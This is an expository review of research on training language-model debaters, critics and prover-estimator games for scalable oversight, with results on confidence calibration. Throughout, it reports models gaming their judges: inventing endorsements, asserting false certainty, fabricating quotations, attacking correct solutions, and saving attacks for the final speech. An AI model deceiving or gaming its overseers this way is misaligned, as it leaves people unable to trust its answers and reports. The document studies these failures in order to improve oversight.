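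One problem from late in the training concerns nine letters that reach a secretary in order during the day. Each goes on top of a pile, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The model's solution always put letter 9 first after lunch, counted the possible leftovers from the first seven letters and arrived at 2⁷, or 128. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The solution then described an opponent who could find no flaws and a judge who thought the logic was clean, and added "Confident. I'm right," and the real judge accepted 128.

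The judge was told to ignore persuasive language. In its explanation, it repeated the faulty argument and did not mention the self-praise, so it is unclear whether the show of certainty had any effect or the judge just missed the mistake.

A further result suggests why training might favor tricks of presentation. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton rewarded true answers, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. When the judge determined the reward, the gap in reward between the two sets was much smaller. They suspect that a judge's weaknesses are the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If a judge responds to an assertive tone, the model can learn that tone on a few problems and use it on all of them.

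### Debaters trained on assigned sides

An opponent should make some of these tricks less effective, but Anthropic's debate training in 2023 did not make judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, one for debate and one for consultancy. As in earlier experiments, the judge could not see the story and the models were assigned sides. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human judges' verdicts, because the ordinary version sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time and gave overconfident probabilities.

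On each of the training debater's turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The speech that led to the higher average probability from the judge was preferred, and training made speeches like it more likely. Arnesen and colleagues also tried rewarding the logarithm of the judge's probability and the logarithm of the odds, the kinds of reward that Michael and colleagues and Anthropic had used. Debaters trained on the plain probability beat those trained on either logarithm, winning just under 60% of their debates.

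During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The consultant also went from persuading the judge 36% of the time to about half the time, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start. The consultant quoted about 70% fewer, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had not taken part in the training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so part of their skill probably came from exploiting the trained judge.

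Arnesen and colleagues reason that a tactic cannot make a judge more accurate if it works equally well for true and false claims. Something in the trained speeches must therefore have helped the true side more, and the extra quotations are the obvious candidate.

Tone is probably not what convinces the judge, at least in the debate that Arnesen and colleagues print. Two copies of a fully trained debater argued about why a family in a story is travelling. One wrote that the trip "is explicitly stated as a missionary endeavor," and supported this with a character's hopes of having many children. The other wrote that the motive "is explicitly stated as financial gain," and quoted a grandfather's boast about a fortune he had made. Neither quotation states a reason for the trip. Both debaters overstated their evidence in the same words, so the judge had to compare the quotations.

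The opponent's objections did not seem to keep debaters in check either. Averaged over all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time in debates, 75% when they read two consultants' speeches side by side, and 68% with a single consultant. The paired consultants had never seen each other's arguments, so most of debate's benefit over a single consultant came from giving judges a case for each answer. One-turn debates, which left no room for a reply, also produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates. An opponent may still have helped during training by making unsupported assertions look weak next to a quotation.

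### A critic in the mathematics runs

In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, training could not improve the debaters' answers because the answers were assigned to them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's proposer chose its own answer, and in their debate runs the same model also played the critic. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

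| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Training on true answers sets a rough upper limit for a judge. It scored 77.30, which was 4.67 points above the judge without a critic, at 72.63. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 2.11 points to 74.74, closing 45% of the gap.

That percentage is less certain than it looks, because it is the ratio of two small differences and relies on a single run with true answers. If the real peak of that run were 75.85%, the bottom of its estimated range, the critic would have closed 66% of the gap. A developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton give more weight to what happened after the peak. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for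 much longer.

To keep two-player training stable, the debate run used model updates a quarter of the usual size, and only about half of its training examples taught the model to solve problems. After the same number of steps, the debate-trained proposer had therefore had less practice at convincing the judge, so some of the hacking may only have been delayed. However, both players seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through, and accuracy held up after that.

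The proposer stopped impersonating the judge, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic became less candid. It had instructions to act as an "honest broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Critics instructed to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Some of the critics' objections identified steps the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers.

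Unlike the verdicts of Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics, this critic's disagreement gave the judge almost no information. In a separate experiment, the model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for that, so it did not lack the knowledge. When it was rewarded instead for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade.

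Two of the printed debates show that the critic's certainty had become a poor guide to whether an answer was wrong. In one, the proposer had taken the minimum of an expression at a value that its variables could not reach. In the other, it had correctly found both values of x that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence. Both times, the critic told the judge that the answer was wrong because of a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its instructions. The judge would have rejected both solutions if it had followed the critic's tone, but it worked through the algebra and reached the right verdict in each case.

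### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on keeping the critic brief. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its speeches grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer speeches. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that accuracy then collapsed. They settled on limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, penalised speeches that went over, and left the critic's private reasoning unlimited.

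A word limit restrains tone only indirectly, since an emphatic claim like "this is beyond question" can be short. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and emphatic and sometimes dominated the debates, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The limit may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error it has found. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think current models will hack the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

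Other remedies were less successful. Showing the judge two solutions side by side and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster hacking than showing it one. Arnesen and colleagues' judges had benefited from seeing two cases together, but their consultants had not trained under that arrangement. A model that is rewarded when its solution looks better than a rival can learn to exploit the comparison.

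### Right answers from a judge who is often wrong

Debate training can affect the accuracy of the proposer's answers, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts and the honesty of the speeches, and one can improve without the others improving. Brown-Cohen and Kenton discuss similar runs by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the proposer's answers became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The debaters could already solve most of the mathematics collection used in the runs, so Wells and colleagues gave them only a short space for reasoning to leave room for improvement.

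The critic in those runs learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the longer version of the debate, it also learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge. The proposer's accuracy rose anyway, and with the weak judge it rose further than it did without a critic, although this comparison rests on one run of each kind.

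A judge who is getting worse can still train a model to answer correctly, because training responds to the difference in reward between answers, and a harsh judge may still be harsher on wrong answers than on correct ones. The following numbers are invented and assume that 70% of the proposer's answers are correct.

| | Before the critic learns to attack everything | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right answer | 80% | 30% |
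| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 40% | 5% |
| Advantage of being right | 40 points | 25 points |
| Judge's verdict is correct | 74% | 49.5% |

By the end, the judge does no better than chance, but a right answer is still six times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one, so the proposer gains by being right even though it usually loses. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the advantage would be zero and the proposer would have nothing to learn from. This may be part of the problem in the runs without a word limit. But a lack of useful rewards would only stop accuracy from rising. For accuracy to collapse, the judge must have been accepting a few solutions for reasons unrelated to their correctness.

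Training without a critic failed for the same reason. A wrong answer with a page of imaginary endorsements could get a higher reward than a right answer without them, so the reward no longer favoured correct answers.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton saw all three outcomes diverge when they weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than fifty words, so that it could do little checking for itself. The critic came to rely on bluffs, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, with bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easy to sway, but the proposer's accuracy still held up better than it did with the same judge and no critic.

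Adding a rebuttal from the proposer helped further when the judge was weakened. Training with this third speech made the proposer nearly as accurate as training with the ordinary judge and a critic alone. The weakened judge focused more on the mathematics, but the speeches did not become more restrained. The proposer answered the critic with capital letters and accusations of its own, much as competing advisers in Radzevick and Moore's market grew more overconfident together. A rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge, which already performed adequately without one.

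In another set of runs, the proposer's prompt told it to give a convincing wrong answer, and in some the critic's prompt told it to bring about the wrong verdict. At first, the proposer made unexplained leaps to false answers, and it once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." During training it learned to ignore the prompt, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The critic, facing the weakened judge, kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training.

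Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a bluffing critic because they keep only the proposer's first answer. It is a problem for developers who also want to show people the debates as a check on new answers, because the trained critic will attack good and bad answers alike. The proposer and the critic are also the same model under different instructions, so the model that gives the answers has been trained extensively to bluff. Brown-Cohen and Kenton leave the effect of such training on deception to future work.

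### Selecting among speeches that all sound certain

None of these training runs separates the effect of confidence from that of other tactics. As the critics became more emphatic, they also fabricated quotations, quibbled and, where the rules allowed it, wrote at greater length. Any of these could have won the verdicts. The reward-model test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* isolates the effect of a stated confidence score, but it involves no debate or training.

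In a 2026 experiment, the research group Arcadia Alignment instead instructed its debaters never to hedge or concede, and used selection in place of training. For each of 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. After each exchange, a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. Choosing the solution with the highest probability out of several imitates a proposer trained to win, and choosing the critique that lowers the probability most imitates a trained critic.

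With no critic, selecting the solutions the judge favored made answers to programming questions less accurate but improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critic counteracted the hacking, but selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference on average. Rebuttals improved results on the programs and puzzles but worsened them on the proofs, and selecting the best rebuttals had no clear additional benefit. Small benefits could have gone undetected, because the estimates became noisier as selection grew stricter. A follow-up analysis posted in response found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while selecting the strongest critiques usually helped very little.

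This seems to contradict Brown-Cohen and Kenton, whose preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. But picking the best of 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a judge than a full training run does. Over thousands of problems, a proposer could discover a trick that a fixed critic never points out. As Arcadia Alignment acknowledges, selecting among solutions to a single problem cannot reveal tricks that work across all problems.

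Every critic was told to be certain, so the better critiques presumably won on their content. Selecting the most persuasive critiques improved the results on five of the ten programming questions, and on those five the successful critiques tended to include an input that made the program fail. On one question where no critic could find such an input, selection made the proposer's answers worse.

Two critiques from this experiment disputed the same wrong formula, which was supposed to give the average number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every point of a network of arms around a centre. The less persuasive critique went through several cases, dismissed the formula's match in each as an accident, and still insisted that it "cannot be correct for all N and M". The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The more persuasive critique used the case of two points joined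 to the centre, where the formula gives 6 steps, and asserted that the true answer was 4, after which the judge gave the solution zero chance of being right.

The true answer is 5. The first step reaches one of the outer points, and reaching the other takes four more on average. So the formula fails here and the judge was right to reject it, but the calculation that persuaded the judge was wrong. The losing critique examined the same case but made a different mistake and got 6. Both critiques were equally insistent, and the judge, which had to answer in one word without reasoning, preferred the one that offered a definite number. A false figure stated just as firmly might also have persuaded the judge to reject a correct formula.

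Researchers could measure how tone affects verdicts using existing critiques from several stages of a training run. Another model would remove the emphasis and claims of certainty while keeping every objection, and the same judge would see both versions. The difference in verdicts would show how much confident delivery influenced the judge at each stage, and whether it had more influence against wrong solutions than right ones. To find out whether tone shapes what debaters learn, researchers would need a second training run in which the judge saw only rewritten critiques.

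## Trials of debate rules that make stated confidence informative

Developers can correct debaters' confidence scores, train debaters to state more accurate ones, replace the scores with a record of past performance, or build probabilities into the rules of the debate. Researchers have tried the first three mostly in group discussions, where participants aren't rewarded for persuading each other.

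### Corrected scores in group discussion

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* describes ConfMAD, a system in which two models see each other's confidence while they discuss a question. Every discussion paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each model first answered alone, giving its reasons and a confidence from 0 to 100, and then the two took turns speaking, twice each.

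Platt scaling calibrated each model's raw confidence scores before its partner saw them. This method fits a two-parameter logistic curve relating raw scores to the chance of being right, here using the models' answers to a separate sample of questions with known answers. If a model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 95, its partner sees a score of about 70. The table shows accuracy with and without this correction.

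| Partner and questions | Better model alone | Discussion without scores | Raw stated scores | Corrected stated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, arithmetic (BIGGSM) | 62.8% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama, mixed reasoning (BBH) | 71.8% | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama, academic subjects (MMLU) | 82.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| Llama, mathematics (MATH) | 60.0% | 69.3% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
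| Phi, arithmetic | 76.0% | 69.3% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| Phi, mixed reasoning | 71.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| Phi, academic subjects | 78.2% | 80.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Phi, mathematics | 73.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

On average, showing raw scores added 2.4 points and correcting them added another 1.2. Part of the first gain may come from how the system settled remaining disagreements between the models. It took the more confident model's answer if there were scores and picked at random if there were none. But the individual models' final answers also improved. With corrected scores, for example, Llama's final accuracy on academic subjects rose from 76.7% to 83.1%. The prompts also told the models to pay special attention to the scores, which may have made them read each other's arguments more critically.

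The correction helped most where raw scores were misleading. One set of discussions between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 used scores based on token probabilities. When the two models disagreed and their scores differed, the model with the right answer had the higher raw score 61% of the time at first, but only 27% after a round of discussion. With corrected scores, the figures were 67% at first and 57% after the round.

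Correcting scores with a logistic curve that has a positive slope never changes the order of one model's scores. It can change which of two models looks more confident only if they have different curves. Debate training usually uses copies of one model, which would share a curve, so the copy with the higher raw score would also have the higher corrected score. A judge who simply sided with the higher score would therefore pick the same winner with or without the correction.

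The curves also came from first-round answers only, and confidence can drift later. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averages over whole tasks hid overconfidence that appeared late.

A wider test found almost no benefit from sharing confidence scores. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) ran ConfMAD on 30 pairs of open models, six for each of five question sets. They compared its F1 score, a measure related to accuracy, with that of the better model in each pair working alone. ConfMAD with stated confidence did worse on four sets and better only on academic subjects, losing an average of 3.4 points. Discussion without stated confidence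 lost 3.6 points, so most of the loss came from the discussion itself, and stating confidence did not prevent it. Three of the four sets on which ConfMAD did worse asked about hate speech or the opinions in a text, where the right label can be ambiguous.

Elahi and colleagues got better results with a rule that accepted a model's revised answer only if discussion had raised its confidence by a set amount. They also studied how to combine two debaters' confidence scores. Suppose one debater is 90% sure of A, the other is 80% sure of B, and exactly one is right. If their scores were independent evidence, A would have a 69% chance of being right. But debaters who have read each other's reasoning partly repeat the same evidence. Counting the combined evidence at about 65% of its apparent strength typically fit the data best, which lowers A's chance to 63%.

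### Training models to give and read confidence

Models can also learn to state more accurate scores and to make better use of other speakers' scores. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to do both. Five copies of a model discussed each question for five rounds, rating their confidence from 0 to 10. Leaving out scaling constants, the reward for an answer was

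λ₁z + λ₂[z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w)],

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, w is the stated confidence converted to a probability, and the two λs are weights. The part in square brackets is a logarithmic scoring rule. A speaker who is right 70% of the time can expect −0.61 from it by stating 70%, and −0.93 by stating 95%. The models first learned to state their confidence. They then learned to revise their answers after seeing the other copies' reasoning and scores, so they could earn more by working out when a score was worth following.

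On hard questions, which the models answered correctly about half the time, AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. The reported Brier scores also improved, but they seem too low to fit these figures. Wang, Luo and colleagues had trained Qwen3-8B with a Brier penalty without improving its AUROC. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues began with examples whose confidence depended on how often repeated answers agreed, so the model started with a wider range of scores. Zhu and colleagues also had to choose hard questions, because on an ordinary mix the model was usually right with a confidence of 10, which left little variation to learn from.

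The table shows accuracy averaged over six question sets. "Varied" means the discussion started with five answers, chosen from ten to include as many different ones as possible.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Majority vote of five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Untrained discussion | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Trained without confidence, varied | 74.0% | 70.0% |
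| Trained with confidence, varied | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Trained with confidence, not varied | 75.5% | 70.9% |

The two "varied" rows give the fairest test of confidence, and they differ by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The gain over untrained discussion is larger, but much of it apparently came from learning to choose among other speakers' answers, with or without scores.

Training also led the models to stop engaging with one another and write only a final answer. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", with a weight of 5, compared with 10 for a right answer and 3 for accurate confidence. A model can use such phrases without considering anyone's argument, so the reward could encourage models to pretend to engage.

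Zhu and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model of discussion, that weighting answers by confidence makes the group's belief in the right answer rise on average, whereas without weights it stays level. The proof assumes that more confident answers are more often right, but training for persuasion might undo that relationship.

### Accurate confidence in a model that must win

The simplest way to train a single model is to give it a reward of 1 for a right answer and subtract a Brier penalty. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports q honestly, its expected reward is q − q(1 − q), which equals q². This grows with q, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence.

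Under a logarithmic penalty, deliberate nonsense can score higher than an honest answer. If the reward is 1 for a right answer plus the natural-log score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, averages −0.07, while deliberate nonsense stated with zero confidence scores zero. With the Brier penalty, the 60% answer averages 0.36 and nonsense still scores zero. The logarithmic rule is better at discouraging false certainty, but developers who use it have to give right answers more weight, as Zhu and colleagues did.

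In these schemes, accuracy and honest confidence do not conflict, because stating higher confidence cannot make an answer right. But it can help win a debate, so when debaters are rewarded for winning the verdict, the stated confidence that earns the most reward is higher than what the debater believes, as in the debater's problem. If sides are assigned, rewarding right answers doesn't help either, because the debater can't change its answer.

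Pressure to exaggerate confidence would worsen calibration but might not worsen discrimination, because scores that are exaggerated uniformly stay in the same order until they reach 100%. Researchers could test this by taking a model with good confidence scores and training it further on judges' verdicts, once with a scoring penalty and once without. If AUROC on new questions fell in both runs, the penalty would have failed to preserve the information a judge needs.

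### Track records in place of claims

A group can also judge speakers by their past accuracy rather than their stated confidence. In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave three agents running the same model a memory of past discussions and their outcomes. In a new discussion, each agent retrieved similar past cases and compared its peers' current arguments with what they had argued then. A peer's reliability was the share of its answers in those cases that had been right, with more weight given to answers whose arguments were closer to its current one.

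Suppose a peer's new argument has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to three of that peer's past arguments, and the first and third accompanied right answers. The new argument's reliability is (0.9 + 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.65. The system marked arguments with reliability above 0.55 as high confidence and those below 0.45 as low confidence, and left the rest unmarked.

The agents also saw the retrieved cases themselves, so Jin and colleagues tested each part separately.

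| Average accuracy on four question sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 57.1% | 77.1% | 48.4% |
| Reliability labels only | 57.6% | 78.2% | 48.4% |
| Past cases only | 58.5% | 76.8% | 49.0% |
| Both | 60.7% | 78.0% | 50.5% |

Labels alone made little difference, but adding them to the past cases raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. Labels could also help an agent resist a mistaken majority. On engineering questions where most of the Qwen2.5 agents had started out wrong, agents with the right answer abandoned it 41% of the time without labels and 26% with them. On economics questions, labels did not reduce such losses, but agents with wrong answers corrected them 8% of the time without labels and 17% with them.

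With this method, the judge in a debate would see how often arguments like the current one had been right. That could help even when both debaters are copies of one model, because they make different arguments. But debaters trained against such a judge might learn to imitate the wording of successful arguments. Jin and colleagues also warn that a memory built from systematic mistakes could reinforce a wrong consensus. If the record used past verdicts instead of known outcomes, it would measure how often a debater had persuaded the judge.

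### Probabilities inside the game

Prover-estimator debate uses probabilities, but the judge doesn't have to trust them. The prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks her case into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only gives probabilities. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to handle the hidden-flaw arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano. The rules below are from the version they revised in July 2026.

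1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A random draw using Bob's probability comes out true or false, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
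4. If these imply a different probability for the main claim from the one Bob gave, Alice gains the difference on average, provided she named the right direction. If she named the wrong one, she loses it.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with higher stakes. In the last round, the judge decides whether one small claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to Bob's error.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. He is like a bookmaker who must post odds and let Alice bet on either side. If she can tell that his odds are wrong, he loses money, whether he was overconfident or underconfident.

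Suppose one coin in three boxes of coins is forged. Alice and Bob can both tell this from the total weight, but neither knows which box the forged coin is in. Alice falsely claims that every coin is genuine, and splits this into three claims, one for each box. In the older form of recursive debate, Bob must choose one box to dispute. He has a two-in-three chance of choosing a box with no forged coin, in which case Alice wins.

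In the new game, Bob gives the main claim 0% and each box a 67% chance of being clean, and says that exactly one box is not clean. These numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from step 4. Whichever box she picks, the judge finds it clean two times out of three, so on average she cannot profit by betting either way. If she had admitted that a coin was forged, she would have won the opening reward.

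Now suppose Alice truthfully claims that the coins are Roman. Under the agreed rule, the claim is accepted if at least two of three tests, on the metal, the lettering and the wear, support it. All three do, but Bob gives the claim a 20% chance of being true. Alice says this is too low. If Bob then gives each test a nearly 100% chance of supporting the claim, his numbers imply that the coins are almost certainly Roman, and Alice gains about 0.8 of that round's stake. To stay consistent with 20%, he has to give at least one test a chance below 47%. Alice picks that test, the judge confirms that it supports the claim, and she gains more than half of a larger stake.

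The example works because no single test decides the result. If all three tests had to succeed, Bob could defend his 20% by giving each one a 73% chance. For a proof with a hundred necessary steps, he could give each step 99.2%, and Alice would gain almost nothing by picking any of them, even if the proof was sound. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability, which means that if Bob's error on each subclaim is at most ε, the error on the main claim is at most ρε for some modest ρ. The value of ρ is 1.5 for the two-out-of-three rule and 100 for the hundred-step proof.

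### What the theorem guarantees

An honest Alice also has to be able to answer every subclaim in her argument. If she can, and the argument is stable and d levels deep, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final stake, whatever Bob does. The second half of the theorem limits a dishonest Alice. Whatever her strategy, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average reward to at most that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This limit holds even when the argument is unstable, so instability may make an honest Alice lose but does not help a dishonest one.

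With a ρ of 4 and five levels, an honest Alice is sure of a reward of only 1/4,096 of the final stake, and trainers would need about a thousand debates to get a useful signal. The bound on Bob's computing power also grows quickly with the number of subclaims at each level. One factor in that bound is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train one. It constructs him through repeated corrections that use the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure in practice. The 2025 version also had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake.

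Stability is a demanding condition. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter post about the original version, that many independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but that a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. In a comment on the post, Beth Barnes pointed out that the condition excludes proofs in which every step must be right, and thought the result should not change people's minds much about hidden flaws. In 2020 she had described the difficulty of accepting sound arguments of this kind while rejecting flawed ones, and the new game rejects both. Irving agreed, and added in another reply that Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows. A much stronger prover could make arguments that Bob could not assess.

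The final decision still depends on the judge, and a judge who makes systematic mistakes about small claims will reward the wrong player. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem open. Tone should have less influence than in an ordinary debate, though, because the judge sees only a small piece of supporting material from the prover, without the context of the debate.

### A trial with small models

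In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator. They started with two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 1 billion parameters, and later used models with 3 and 8 billion. Each debate was about whether a proposed answer to a question on a long passage was correct. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash served as the judge, using a majority vote over several checks. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates, using a Brier score based on the judge's labels, and trained the prover after every fifth batch.

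Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without clearly improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or near zero, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a printed debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave them all probabilities near 50%. The larger models did not solve these problems.

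Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. Simpler explanations fit their results at least as well. A prover that trains once every five batches gets at most 20 updates in a run of 100, which may be too few to change it. The theory's guarantee for honest provers also assumes that Alice can produce a stable argument and answer every part of it, which the small models could not do. The estimator failed even though it learned directly from labelled subclaims, which is an easier task than it has in the theory. This suggests that noisy labels or limited reading ability made the experiment fail before the game's incentives could have an effect.

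Success with a 1-billion-parameter model would have been strong evidence that the method is practical. The failure shows that correct incentives are not enough to make weak models learn the game, but it provides little evidence about capable models. It provides none about hidden flaws, because the debates were shallow and Guan and Hou did not plant any. They propose first checking the judge's labels, then training the estimator on well-formed subclaims until its probabilities are accurate, and finally training both players together. A failure after those steps would be much better evidence against the game itself.

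### Which remedies need known answers

Correcting scores, training confidence and keeping track records all require knowing which answers were right. ConfMAD uses this information to fit its curves, Zhu and colleagues use it to calculate rewards, and Jin and colleagues use it to fill the memory. A program that runs code or checks proofs could supply some of it. In theory, prover-estimator debate needs only a judge who is right about the small claims at the end, so it is the best suited of these methods to questions that nobody can answer directly.

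The other methods could still be useful if what models learn on checkable questions carries over to questions that can't be checked, and there is limited evidence that it does. On two sets of science questions that Zhu and colleagues left out of training, their confidence-trained models beat a majority vote by 1.5 and 3.1 points for Qwen, and by 6.2 and 5.0 for Llama. But those questions also had definite answers and a similar format, so the gains do not show whether confidence stays accurate on research or policy questions, where a model might have learned different habits.

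### Penalties, last words and rewriting

Three simpler proposed changes target the tactics that critics learned in the training runs. The account below of how they might work is based on reasoning, not results.

Trainers could penalize a critic when an objection turns out to be baseless. Suppose an attack succeeds 70% of the time against a wrong solution and 30% of the time against a right one, while conceding scores zero. Without a penalty, the critic should always attack. If trainers audit 10% of debates and deduct ten wins for each baseless attack they find, the critic should attack only when it thinks the solution is more likely wrong than right. If they deduct only three wins, the critic still has no reason to concede, because the expected penalty only cancels the expected gain from attacking a right solution.

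Audits need known answers, or at least objections specific enough to check. A critic could avoid penalties by being vague, so the rules would have to require critics to name a particular error. That requirement would penalise an honest critic who has good reason to think there is a flaw but cannot find it, unless the critic could state a probability instead.

If both sides wrote their closing speeches at the same time, neither would have the advantage of speaking last, which the critic in the runs by Wells and colleagues learned to exploit. The proposer still could not answer a late attack, but it could make one too. Banning new claims in closing speeches would address the tactic more directly. Both rules can be used when the correct answer is unknown, but they are unlikely to curb overconfidence by themselves. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously and still became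 more confident in every round.

Finally, another model could remove certainty markers before the judge reads a debate, including phrases like "this is beyond question", capital letters, bold type and hedges. Debaters would then gain nothing by using them. This rule also works without known answers, and the EMBER results suggest that it would reduce accuracy only slightly, because judges did about as well when both responses had the same tone as when both were plain.

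The rewriting model would have to distinguish tone from content, because deleting "probably" from "the drug probably works" could turn an honest statement into a false one. Debaters might also find other ways to seem sure, such as giving a precise but invented figure. One possible compromise is to have the model remove emphasis but keep any uncertainty that is part of the claim, and to let each debater state a single probability, which trainers score whenever the answer is known.
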